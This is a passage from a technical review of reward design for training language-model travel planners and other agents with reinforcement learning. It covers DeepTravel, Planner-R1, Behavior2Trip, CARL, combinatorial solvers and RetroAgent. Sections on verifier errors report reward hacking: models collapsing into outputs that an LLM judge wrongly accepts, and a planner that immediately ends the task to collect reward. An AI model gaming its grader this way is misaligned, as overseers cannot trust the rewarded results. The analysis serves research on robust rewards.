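| Full DeepTravel | 20.2 | 21.4 | 49.8 | 70 |

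The measured benefit of replay depends on the baseline. The full version of DeepTravel scored 11 to 13 points higher than the version without replay on hard queries, and 10 points higher on queries from the app. It scored only 6 to 7 points higher than standard GRPO on hard queries, and 2 points higher on the app's queries. The two baselines should perform similarly, since DeepTravel without replay is essentially GRPO with the uninformative groups removed, yet they differ by 8 points on the app's queries. Something other than replay, perhaps chance variation between training runs, can therefore change the results by several points. Both comparisons favour replay on hard queries, where it should help most, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

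The verifier ablations are partly circular because the test uses both checks, so a planner trained without one of them is tested on a requirement that its training never rewarded. Without the first check, the pass rate on the app's queries fell to 26.5%, well below that of the model with only supervised training. But the annotators passed 66% of this version's plans, only two fewer in 50 than for the full version. Without the second check, they passed six fewer in 50 than for the full version. This fits Ning and colleagues' view that the second check contributes more, although a difference of that size could be chance.

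None of these versions used a weighted sum or a separate quality score, so the ablations can't show whether an all-or-nothing reward works better than either.

### Where the 82% comes from

The 32-billion-parameter planner passed on 62.8% of the 6,224 real queries that Ning and colleagues collected from DiDi's app between June and August. The verifier used in training judged those results. The planner's higher headline figure, 82%, comes from human annotators, who judged 50 cases drawn from both the online and the offline results.

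| Model | Hard offline queries, added constraints (%) | Queries from the app (%) | Human verdict, 50 cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTravel, 32B | 35.8 | 62.8 | 82 |
| Same model, supervised training only | 17.5 | 50.0 | 66 |
| DeepTravel, 8B | 21.4 | 49.8 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1 | 52.9 | 72 |
| Kimi K2 | 21.4 | 53.6 | 64 |
| OpenAI o1 | 17.7 | 30.9 | 54 |
| OpenAI o3 | 15.7 | 29.2 | 52 |
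| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 9.0 | 32.9 | 38 |

With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 82% runs from about 71% to 93%. The lead over o3 is too large to attribute to chance, but the lead over DeepSeek-R1 is five plans and could be chance. All the baselines date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken them. The test also didn't measure what customers did with the plans, whereas Trip.com's trial recorded how many plans users accepted.

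Another reason the automatic results favour the DeepTravel planners is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the supervised examples, judged the plans during training and then graded the tests. Only the DeepTravel planners had been trained on its judgments.

The annotators' guidelines have seven yes-or-no criteria. Some are hard constraints, such as feasible connections and real, bookable hotels. Others concern the service, such as a clear explanation within 200 seconds and a match with the traveller's past preferences. In a separate breakdown of 50 cases from the app, up to half of the plans contained factual errors before reinforcement learning, and fewer than 20% did afterwards. This drop is the best evidence that the second check worked, because people checked the plans for invented facts.

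### How far the verifier agrees with people

The verifier and the annotators rank the 13 models that Ning and colleagues compare in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the pass rates on the app's queries and the human verdicts. They agree less well on individual plans. If the 50 cases were typical of the app's queries, the verifier would have passed about 63% of the plans and the annotators 82%, so the two would disagree on at least 19%.

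Agreement is therefore at most about 81%. *ParaAgent* (2026) also trains an agent with a language-model judge, and that judge matched human labels on 81% to 89% of verdicts, depending on the criterion.

Some of the plans that only the verifier rejected may have had real faults. The verifier compares a plan with every tool response, while an annotator can easily overlook a wrong departure time. It may also have rejected plans for lacking a backup, which the annotators' criteria don't mention. Either way, DeepTravel's verifier seems stricter than people, which is unusual for a language model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that language-model judges tend to accept too much.

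### Wrong verdicts under a strict gate

A false pass rewards an infeasible plan, and a false failure gives a feasible plan no reward. Suppose a planner writes four itineraries for the Myrtle Beach trip, one feasible and three that include the imaginary guesthouse.

| Verifier's mistake | Rewards | Advantage of the feasible plan | Advantages of the guesthouse plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
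| One false pass | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00, −1.00, −1.00 |
| One false failure | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| One of each | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |

A false pass reinforces a plan with an invented guesthouse as strongly as the real plan. A false failure removes the training signal, and in DeepTravel it would also send a solved query to the store of failures. When both happen, training pushes the planner in the wrong direction. If the reward were a weighted sum of several checks, one wrong verdict would change only part of it.

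DeepTravel's chain of checks makes false failures more likely and false passes less likely, because a plan must pass every check. If each check wrongly fails 3% of sound plans and the errors are independent, a sound plan with seven tool calls passes all eight of its checks only 78% of the time.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. Let FP be the share of infeasible plans that pass and FN the share of feasible plans that fail. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that in GRPO the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad answers by

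$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad J = 1-\text{FP}-\text{FN}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, training favours good answers on average. If it is negative, training favours bad ones.

Suppose only 5% of a planner's attempts are feasible and the verifier is wrong 10% of the time in each direction. Out of 1,000 plans, 45 feasible and 95 infeasible ones pass, so about two thirds of the rewarded plans are unusable. J is still 0.8, because 90% of feasible plans pass and only 10% of infeasible ones do. The gap in average advantage between feasible and infeasible plans falls from 4.6 with a perfect verifier to 2.3, so the planner still learns in the right direction but more slowly. False passes did more harm than false failures in code-generation experiments that Gupta and Joshi review. A model scored 20.8 with an accurate verifier. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when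 most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes.

### Models that learn to trigger false passes

The formula assumes that errors don't depend on how a plan is written. If a particular phrase or omission reliably produces a false pass, reinforcement learning makes that phrase or omission more common. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this dependence matters more than the error rate. In one case they review, a judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

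Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a setting closer to DeepTravel's, in which a language model (the verifier) checks answers against a written list of criteria. They trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models recheck the verifier's verdicts. With a weak verifier on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, the weak verifier had agreed with the three stronger models on 83% of criteria, and the strong verifier on 92%.

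The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. A travel verifier would make the same mistake if it passed a riverside hotel without free cancellation when the user had asked for both. DeepTravel's pass rates under human evaluation rose during reinforcement learning, from 58% to 70% for the smaller model and from 66% to 82% for the larger, so any exploitation of such mistakes did not cancel out the improvement. A pass rate from the training verifier could not have revealed such exploitation.

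Scripts can be exploited too. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on TravelPlanner learned to immediately call the tool that ends the task. It gave the same response to every request and still collected a high reward for the easier constraints. The original reward checked the harder constraints only after a plan had met all the easier ones. The fix was to check each harder constraint once the plan had met the corresponding easier one.

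Scripts and a language model can also be used together to check plans. *TREK* uses only fixed rules, on the grounds that a language-model judge cannot certify that a plan is executable, and Qu and colleagues kept such judges out of Trip.com's training. In DeepTravel, the tools return train numbers, times and prices that a script could compare with the plan. The language model would then only have to judge what is hard to write as a rule, such as whether a hotel 800 metres from the river is near enough for the user.

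## Planner-R1: partial credit for hard constraints behind a format check

DeepTravel gives no reward to a plan with any fault. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains LinkedIn's travel planner with partial credit for each check that its plan passes, as long as the plan is in the right format. The paper varied the amount of partial credit and trained each version five times.

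The reward for a finished plan is

$$r = F\left(\lambda_1 c+\lambda_2 u+\lambda_3 C+\lambda_4 U+\lambda_5 P\right)$$

F is 1 if the plan follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. The format is a machine-readable list of days, with fields for the city, transport, attractions, accommodation and meals. The term c is the fraction of TravelPlanner's commonsense checks that the plan passes, and u is the fraction of the user's stated requirements that it meets. C is 1 only if the plan passes every commonsense check, U is 1 only if it meets every stated requirement, and P is 1 only if it does both. The five terms other than F all measure hard constraints, so the reward gives no credit for quality. A plan earns partial credit for feasibility only if it passes the format check.

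Zhu and colleagues compared three sets of weights. The dense setting gives all five terms a weight of 1. The category setting keeps only C, U and P, and the sparse setting keeps only P. The table applies them to the Myrtle Beach request, whose only stated requirement is the budget, on the assumption that an invented hotel also fails the budget check, as it does in the benchmark's own scoring.

| Plan | Dense | Category | Sparse |
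|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeats a restaurant | 2.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Exceeds the budget | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Books the invented guesthouse | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Five runs for each reward

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning. They trained on 180 of the benchmark's 225 training and validation requests. The table gives the final pass rate on the 1,000 test requests after 500 training steps, with 95% confidence intervals. The curriculum moves from the dense reward to the category reward and then to the sparse one.

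| Reward | 8B model (%) | 32B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.9 ± 4.3 | 42.3 ± 8.0 |
| Category | 13.3 ± 23.2 | 44.1 ± 9.4 |
| Sparse | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 44.3 ± 14.1 |
| Curriculum | 27.1 ± 12.6 | 47.0 ± 6.9 |

The 32B model learned under every reward, and the differences between its scores are well within the intervals. The 8B model needed the dense reward. Zhu and colleagues report that it collapsed in three of five runs with the category reward and in all five with the sparse reward.

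In the sparse runs, the model probably never started learning. Before training, it delivered no usable plan for any test request, so its groups were probably all silent. The 32B model started with a final pass rate of 0.6%. Each training step produced 128 plans, so at that rate more than half of the steps would include at least one feasible plan, which is enough for learning to start.

Even the dense reward is zero until the model happens to write a plan in the right format. When one plan in a group is correctly formatted, it gets a large advantage even if it earns only half a point. Under the sparse reward, it would also have to pass every check to earn anything.

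The category runs failed differently. Their average of 13.3% fits three runs at zero and two at about 33%, which would give an interval of ±22.6, close to the reported ±23.2. The share of plans passing all commonsense checks, 30.2% ± 51.9, fits three runs at zero and two at about 75%. But the five runs delivered a plan for 99.9% of requests and met all the user's stated requirements in 48.6%, slightly more than with the dense reward. Even if the two successful runs had met those requirements in 60% of plans, the other three would have averaged 41%.

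The collapsed runs had therefore learned to satisfy the user's requirements while breaking at least one commonsense rule in nearly every plan. Such a plan scores one point out of three under the category reward. Fixing one of several commonsense faults doesn't raise that score, so the reward doesn't encourage fixing them one at a time. The dense reward adds an eighth of a point for each fault fixed.

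With the dense reward and longer training, the 8B model reached 56.4% after 3,000 steps and the 32B model reached 56.9% after 2,000. The 8B model needed less than a third of the computation to reach 90% of the 32B model's best score. Both models still often exceeded the budget. The 8B model also kept inventing places, while the 32B model more often chose accommodation that broke a rule, such as a minimum stay.

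### Sparse rewards after supervised training

Wu and colleagues tested similar rewards on models that had first learned from successful examples. They also gave a reward of 0 to plans with format errors. The table shows final pass rates on the same 1,000 test requests.

| Training | 1.5B model (%) | 3B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense reward | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
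| Category reward | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Sparse reward | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Dense, then sparse | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

None of the models collapsed, and even the 1.5B model learned from the sparse reward. This suggests that the planner's initial success rate matters more than its size. At an initial success rate of 6.9%, about 44% of groups of eight plans would contain a feasible one if all requests were equally difficult.

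Sparse rewards never came first at any model size, so Wu and colleagues conclude that they are suboptimal. But sparse rewards trailed the best reward by at most 3.3 points, and the table has only one result per setting. In *Planner-R1*, the interval for the 32B model with the dense reward implies a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs, so differences of 2 or 3 points could easily come from the random seed.

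The choice of training requests made a larger difference. A 3B model reached 25.9% when trained only on hard requests and 49.9% when trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to successful plans being scarce on hard requests. Easy requests can therefore supply some of the training signal that partial credit would otherwise provide.

The dense reward may also hurt performance on tasks other than travel planning. After training with it, the 7B model's average accuracy on seven question-answering tests fell from 41.9% to 36.7%, while the category reward raised it to 42.9%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the density of the reward, but the sparse reward also lowered accuracy, to 38.7%. Zhu and colleagues found that the models they trained with a dense reward mostly maintained or improved their scores on other planning, instruction-following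 and tool-use tests.

### Do all the weightings favour the same planner?

Zhu and colleagues write that the same policy is optimal in all three settings. This is correct if the planner can satisfy every constraint. A feasible plan has the highest reward in every column of the Myrtle Beach table, so a perfect planner would choose it under any positive weights.

TravelPlanner guarantees that a feasible plan exists, but a model may be unable to find it. The trained planners still failed on more than four in ten requests. On those requests, the reward weights determine which constraint it is better to break. The dense reward gives 2.875 to a plan that repeats a restaurant and 2 to one that exceeds the budget. Doubling the weight on C would raise the over-budget plan's score to 3 and reverse the ranking. The category reward scores the two plans equally, and the sparse reward gives neither any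 credit.

The weights can also favour a planner that never succeeds. Suppose one planner always repeats a restaurant, for a dense reward of 2.875. Another produces a feasible plan with probability p and otherwise books the invented guesthouse. The second planner earns more on average if

$$5p+0.875(1-p)\;>\;2.875$$

which requires p to be above about 48%. Under the category reward, the threshold is one third, and under the sparse reward any chance of success is enough. If p is 40%, the dense reward therefore favours the planner with a final pass rate of zero, while the other two favour the one that succeeds 40% of the time.

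*TREK* includes requests that have no feasible plan because the route is impossible, a place doesn't exist or the budget is too small. If a planner had to write an itinerary anyway, the reward weights would determine even a perfect planner's choice.

### The shaping theorem

Zhu and colleagues call their partial credit "proper reward shaping". Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide learning towards a goal, but it can go wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in circles.

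Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus avoids this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state of the task. For a travel planner, Φ might count the checks that the unfinished itinerary already passes. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, adding a real hotel might raise the potential from 3 to 4 and earn 1 point. Replacing it with an invented one would lose that point again, so the planner cannot profit by switching back and forth. With discounting, individual steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

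*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total for an attempt that starts in state s₀ and ends after T steps in state s_T. If G is the original total, the shaped total is

$$G' = G+\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state is the same for every plan, so its potential cannot affect which plan is best. The final term vanishes in an endless task with discounting and a bounded potential. In a task that ends, the designer can remove it by setting the potential of every final state to zero, which means the planner loses all its partial credit when it finishes.

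*Planner-R1* doesn't discount rewards, and it awards partial credit at the end without taking it back, so a plan that passes seven commonsense checks keeps more credit than one that passes six. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that all the weightings share an optimal policy. Ng and colleagues showed that any bonus the theorem doesn't cover may produce a worse policy unless the task meets further assumptions. Here, the assumption is that every request has a feasible plan that the planner can find.

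A bonus that satisfied the theorem wouldn't have helped the 8B model. With a final potential of zero, each plan's total would be its sparse reward minus a constant. GRPO compares totals within a group, so the constant would cancel and the advantages would be the same as with the sparse reward, under which the model learned nothing. An algorithm that credits each step separately could use the intermediate bonuses. In *Planner-R1*, partial credit helps because it changes the ranking of infeasible plans, so its weights matter whenever the planner fails to produce a feasible one.

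### Behavior2Trip: adding preferences to commonsense

Two planners from 2026 also leave important terms additive. Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior2Trip*, trained a planner that infers a user's preferences from earlier clicks, favourites and bookings. A language model generated these histories by playing users with given tastes, and each contains about 40 actions on average. The reward is

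$$R = P_{\text{action}}+R_{\text{format}}\left(R_{\text{commonsense}}+R_{\text{preference}}\right)$$

The format score is 0 or 1. P_action is −1 if any tool or memory call returns an error, and 0 otherwise.

Preferences can outweigh commonsense constraints even with the format gate. If both scores are shares of checks passed, a plan that meets every preference but only 60% of the commonsense constraints earns 1.6, while a plan that meets every commonsense constraint but only half the preferences earns 1.5. The reward would then favour the first plan, even though it doesn't work.

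The penalty is also large compared with the planner's scores. On easy requests, the trained 8B model passed 56.8% of commonsense checks and 25.0% of preference checks, for a sum of 0.82. One failed call would reduce this to −0.18, less than the 0 for a badly formatted plan with no failed calls. In principle, a planner could raise its reward by avoiding its tools.

The table compares supervised training with reinforcement learning on the 800 hard test requests. GPT-4.1 had no training on the task.

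| Model | Commonsense checks passed (%) | Plans passing all commonsense checks (%) | Preference checks passed (%) | Plans meeting all preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5 | 3.1 | 22.2 | 0.5 |
| 8B, supervised | 54.5 | 4.1 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | 53.3 | 5.1 | 36.9 | 4.3 |
| 14B, supervised | 55.2 | 5.0 | 33.2 | 0.3 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 6.1 | 41.2 | 5.0 |

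These results show little sign of a trade-off between preferences and commonsense constraints. For the 8B model, preferences improved by 4 points while the share of commonsense checks passed fell by 1.2 points, but more plans passed every check. The same model improved on both measures on easy and medium requests, as the 14B model did on hard ones. The low pass rates are a greater concern, since about 95% of plans broke at least one commonsense constraint. Such a planner would get almost no preference reward under a strict gate.

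The reported final pass rates are less reliable than these figures. On medium requests, GPT-4.1 has a final rate of 7.0%, but only 3.0% of its plans passed all commonsense checks, which is impossible if a final pass requires meeting both the commonsense and the hard constraints. In most other rows, the final rate exactly equals the lower of the two category rates. Nearly every plan that passed the category with the lower rate would then also have passed the other, which is unlikely when both rates are around 5%.

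Cheng and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it. The share of requests with a delivered plan fell from 96.5% to 86.7%, as the planner got stuck repeating unsuitable calls. The penalty therefore made the planner more reliable and didn't stop it from using its tools. The final pass rate fell only from 4.75% to 4.32%, about ten requests out of 2,400. Other ablations removed the memory and the rule that excludes tool responses from the training loss. None replaced the sum of commonsense and preferences with a gate, so the experiments don't show which works better.

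### CARL: a bonus for paying attention to constraints

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, added a bonus that doesn't directly measure the plan's quality or feasibility. It measures how much the constraints in the request influence what the model writes. For a request x and an answer y, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is valid}]+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x_{\setminus C})\right]$$

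The first term is 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise. In the second, x∖C is the request with its constraints deleted, and the KL divergence measures how much the model's token probabilities differ between the two versions of the request. The weight α is 0.001.

The bonus is small if deleting the user's wishes from the request barely changes the probability of the itinerary, because the model has then probably ignored them. In Qi and colleagues' example, the user wants to travel from Houston to Fayetteville without driving and to eat Asian food. A model trained without the bonus planned a drive of almost nine hours and dinner at an Italian café, while the model trained with it chose a flight and a Japanese restaurant.

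However, the bonus doesn't distinguish obeying a constraint from reacting to it in the wrong way. A model that always drove when the user ruled out driving could also earn a large bonus. Only the validity term rewards compliance, and an invalid plan keeps its bonus.

The training objective adds the bonus separately from the advantage, so GRPO doesn't rescale it within the group. This avoids the problem in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, where a small bonus determined the whole advantage whenever every attempt failed. Another term penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Qi and colleagues consider this necessary because the model could otherwise increase the KL divergence without limit.

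On TravelPlanner, they trained an 8B model on 45 requests and tested it on the 180 validation requests. They supplied all the travel information, so the model didn't have to search.

| Measure | Validity reward only (%) | With bonus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans passing all commonsense checks | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| Plans meeting all stated requirements | 48.9 | 59.4 |
| Final pass rate | 45.0 | 56.1 |

Both groups of constraints improved, so the bonus caused no visible trade-off at this weight. The 11.1-point gain corresponds to 20 more plans out of 180. Each rate has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of requests, although training runs can also vary.

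A larger weight did cause a trade-off. Qi and colleagues varied the bonus's weight on BlocksWorld, a set of puzzles about rearranging stacked blocks. Accuracy was 73.8% without the bonus, 77.2% at a weight of 0.001 and 75.6% at 0.005, but at 0.01 it fell far below 73.8%. They suggest that the bonus then overwhelmed the main task, as a soft score can in any weighted sum.

The measure of the difference in probabilities also mattered. When Qi and colleagues used squared differences, the bonus rose sharply after about 120 steps and accuracy on the puzzles fell to 0.2%. They didn't test a gate that gave the bonus only to valid plans. Such a gate would have removed the incentive to earn the bonus with invalid plans, but it would also have withheld the bonus from failed attempts, where Qi and colleagues expect it to help most.

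Other BlocksWorld tests support the idea that the improvement came from attention to constraints. Deleting the goal, rather than the constraints, from the comparison request lowered accuracy to 70.4%, below the accuracy reached without a bonus. The bonus also made training less sensitive to wrong verdicts. When Qi and colleagues flipped 10% of the validity rewards at random, accuracy fell by 7.4 points without the bonus and by 2.8 with it.

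### TravelPlanner scores in late 2026

Among these trained planners, the 7B model of Wu and colleagues has the highest final pass rate on the TravelPlanner test set, 62.8%. The *Planner-R1* models follow at 56.9% and 56.4%. *CARL* reports 56.1%, but on the validation requests with all the information supplied, so its result is not directly comparable. GPT-5 scored 21.2% in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but this 2025 model is a poor guide to what the newest general-purpose models could do.

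Some planners get feedback while they write a plan. *HiMAP-Travel*, by Bui and colleagues, reached 52.65% and keeps a running record of costs, places and the mode of transport. If one of its agents proposes a booking that would exceed the budget or repeat a place, the system rejects the booking and reports the violation, so the agent can correct the plan before finishing it.

Systems that use an outside solver score much higher. In a method by Hao and colleagues, a language model translates the request into logical and arithmetic conditions, and a solver searches for a plan that meets them all. Zhu and colleagues cite a score of 93.9% for this method. *CARL* reports 93.3% with GPT-4 as the translator but only 66.7% with Mistral-Large. The solver took 245 seconds per request on average, compared with about 10 seconds for the trained 8B model. The plan can still fail if the language model mistranslates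 the request, as in Trip.com's test of such a system.

Newer systems may do better. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) compares a planning system called Behavior Forest with earlier agents and solver-based methods. On the benchmark-results website Wizwand, the page *Planning on TravelPlanner Easy* lists Behavior Forest as passing 98.33% of easy requests, against 85% for a solver-based system. *Planning on TravelPlanner Medium* lists 93.33% against 90%. These percentages are consistent with 60 requests per level, which would make the difference on medium requests only two plans. Some other figures on the medium page look inconsistent, and neither page covers hard requests.

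All these scores are harder to compare because the plans are put into structured form in different ways. In TravelPlanner's original procedure, as *TREK* notes, GPT-4-Turbo converts the planner's free text into a structured plan before the scripts check it. Wu and colleagues also use a separate model for this step, whereas the *Planner-R1* models must write the structured plan themselves. A conversion model can add errors to an itinerary or fix existing ones, so part of the difference between two scores may come from the conversion.

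## Routing, scheduling and chemical synthesis: problems where quality is measured exactly

People disagree about what makes a trip good, as Trip.com's experts did, so travel planning is a difficult place to test a reward. Delivery routes and factory schedules are easier to score. A script can check whether a route serves every customer and add up its length, and specialised software can usually find the shortest route or one very close to it. The distance from that reference is the optimality gap:

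$$M_o=\frac{f(x)-f(x^*)}{|f(x^*)|}$$

Here f(x) is the length of route x, and f(x*) is the length of the reference route. If the reference is 100 kilometres long, a route of 108 kilometres has a gap of 8%.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven problems of this kind. The model reads a problem described in words and numbers and writes the solution directly, without running any code.

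| Problem | Hard constraints | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | Visit every city once and return to the start | Short route |
| Orienteering | Stay within a distance limit and repeat no stop | Large total of prizes collected at the stops |
| Vehicle routing | Serve every customer once and overload no van | Short total distance |
| Independent set | Choose no two linked points in a network | Many points |
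| Vertex cover | Choose at least one end of every link | Few points |
| Flow shop | Schedule every job once, in one order for all machines | Early finish |
| Job shop | Keep each job's steps in order, with one job at a time on a machine | Early finish |

The reported gaps evidently cover only feasible solutions, so they mean little without the feasibility rate. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had a perfect gap of 0% on independent sets, but only 1% of its answers were feasible.

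### A reward for feasibility and optimality

Jiang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500,000 solutions per problem from specialised solvers. Many of its answers then broke a limit, usually by a small amount. For example, a route was slightly too long, or a van carried slightly too much. This is probably because the best solutions use nearly all the available distance or capacity, so an imprecise copy can easily exceed the limit.

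They then ran GRPO on up to 3,200 further examples per problem, with eight solutions in each group. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}\omega_0+\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m}\omega_i c_i+\frac{\alpha}{1+M_o} & \text{if } \zeta=1\\ 0 & \text{if } \zeta=0\end{cases}$$

The format indicator ζ is 1 if a script can read the solution and 0 otherwise. Each of the m hard checks c is 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it fails. The weights ω, which add up to 1, set how much the format and each check count. In vehicle routing, for example, the weights are 0.2 for the format, 0.1 for starting from the depot, 0.1 for serving every customer exactly once, and 0.6 for respecting the vans' capacity. The last term, which has weight α = 1, rewards a small gap. For orienteering and independent sets, where a higher value is better, this term is the solution's value divided by the reference value.

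As printed, the formula sets the optimality term to 0 only when the format is wrong, but Jiang and colleagues write in discussing their results that the term is 0 for any infeasible solution. The difference matters because, for a route, 1/(1 + M_o) equals the reference length divided by the route's length, so it grows without limit as the route gets shorter.

One of their sample problems has 45 customers, a reference solution 6,644 units long and a customer only 42.6 units from the depot. A van that serves only this customer and returns to the depot travels 85.2 units, which makes the optimality term 78. Ignoring the other 44 customers lowers the reward by 0.1, so the total is 78.9, while a feasible solution that matches the reference earns 2.

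Under the stricter condition, the same route earns 0.9. Every infeasible solution earns less than 1 and every feasible one more than 1, so the reward ranks feasible plans first. It still gives partial credit for passing some of the hard checks. The training code probably used this version, since the trained model did not learn to skip most of its customers.

### Results before and after reinforcement learning

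The table shows results for a single answer before and after reinforcement learning. The last two columns show results when the trained model writes eight answers and a script keeps the best feasible one.

| Problem | Feasible before (%) | Feasible after (%) | Gap before (%) | Gap after (%) | Feasible, best of eight (%) | Gap, best of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 89 | 91 | 2.30 | 2.32 | 100 | 1.07 |
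| Orienteering | 54 | 92 | 2.32 | 4.25 | 100 | 1.85 |
| Vehicle routing | 59 | 80 | 6.02 | 8.27 | 100 | 4.53 |
| Independent set | 80 | 83 | 1.71 | 1.34 | 94 | 1.04 |
| Vertex cover | 98 | 98 | 2.41 | 2.39 | 100 | 1.29 |
| Flow shop | 100 | 100 | 2.22 | 2.12 | 100 | 1.03 |
| Job shop | 100 | 100 | 11.01 | 10.94 | 100 | 8.20 |

Reinforcement learning raised feasibility most in orienteering and vehicle routing, where the model had often gone slightly over a limit. The average gaps on these two problems also grew, which Jiang and colleagues attribute mainly to the harder problems the model now solves. If the old solutions stayed the same, the newly feasible ones would need average gaps of about 7% in orienteering and 15% in vehicle routing to produce the new averages, which is plausible for hard problems. The share of all problems solved to within a given gap, which counts infeasible answers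 as failures, also did not fall noticeably.

Some of the increase may still be a real loss of quality. After training, solutions stayed further below the distance and capacity limits, and in orienteering, unused distance usually means fewer prizes.

Every answer to the scheduling problems was already feasible, so the reward could only improve quality, and the gaps barely changed. Choosing the best of eight answers reduced them much more. Jiang and colleagues did not train a model with only one of the two reward terms or with other weights, so the experiment does not show how much the optimality term contributed or whether a plain sum would have worked as well.

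Sampling several answers works because a script can discard the infeasible ones, but it works less well when failures are concentrated on the same problems. On large networks, a single answer to the independent-set problem was feasible 52% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of eight would be feasible more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 75%, and it rose to only 92% with 64 attempts, evidently because the model kept making similar mistakes on some networks.

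Specialised solvers remain better at most of these tasks. For vehicle routing, a dedicated heuristic found solutions 0.19% shorter than the references, so the references are not always optimal. The language model beat Gurobi, a general-purpose solver, when both had about 11 seconds: its gap to the references was 4.5%, compared with 35% for Gurobi. The language model's main advantage is that users can describe the problem in words.

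### RetroAgent: limits on what quality can cost

A chemist who wants to make a new molecule often works backwards, splitting it into simpler molecules until every ingredient is for sale. *RETROAGENT* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model as an agent to plan such routes. A separate model proposes reactions from a library of 381,302 templates, and the agent chooses which to try. The software rejects invalid or circular steps and checks ingredients against a catalogue of about 23 million molecules, so the main hard constraint left for the agent is to complete the route.

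The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1-\delta_N-\delta_D+p & \text{if the route is complete}\\ -1.5 & \text{if the agent never makes a valid tool call}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\delta_N=\min\left(0.3,\;0.02\max(0,N-20)\right),\qquad \delta_D=\min\left(0.3,\;0.02\max(0,D-20)\right)$$

N is the number of times the agent asks for candidate reactions, and D is the depth of the route in reaction steps. The reward falls by 0.02 for each call beyond 20 and each step beyond 20. The term p subtracts 0.05 for every turn with a tool error or no valid tool call. A complete route with 26 calls, 6 steps and no faulty turns therefore receives a reward of 0.88.

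The caps keep complete routes ranked above incomplete ones. Even with both deductions at their maximum of 0.3, a complete route earns 0.4, while an incomplete one earns −1. Without caps, a complete route that took 130 calls would earn −1.2, less than giving up.

The deduction for faulty turns, however, has no cap. A complete route with the other two deductions at their maximum would earn −1, the same as a failure, after 28 faulty turns. In practice it would take 30, because the software limits routes to 30 steps, which keeps the depth deduction at or below 0.2. This could happen, since training allowed up to 90 turns, but the average late in training was only about 27 turns in total. Capping the deduction for faulty turns at 1 would prevent it. An incomplete route earns −1 however many faulty turns it contains, so the reward discourages errors only when the agent completes a route.

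Capping the deductions does not limit their effect on training, because GSPO rescales rewards within each group. If the other seven attempts in a group all earn 1, a complete route with 21 calls earns 0.98 but gets the same advantage as a failed attempt would.

Zhu, Gan and colleagues varied the deductions and tested each version on 190 difficult molecules.

| Reward | Solved at first attempt (%) | Solved within 200 calls (%) |
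|---|---|---|
| Both deductions | 53.3 | 78.6 |
| No deduction for depth | 51.2 | 73.8 |
| No deduction for calls | 50.8 | 74.1 |
| Both deductions doubled | 48.3 | 75.6 |

Before training, the model solved 4.4% on the first attempt. The deduction for depth also improved quality. With it, the agent found a shorter route than the published one for 38 molecules on average, compared with 31 without it.

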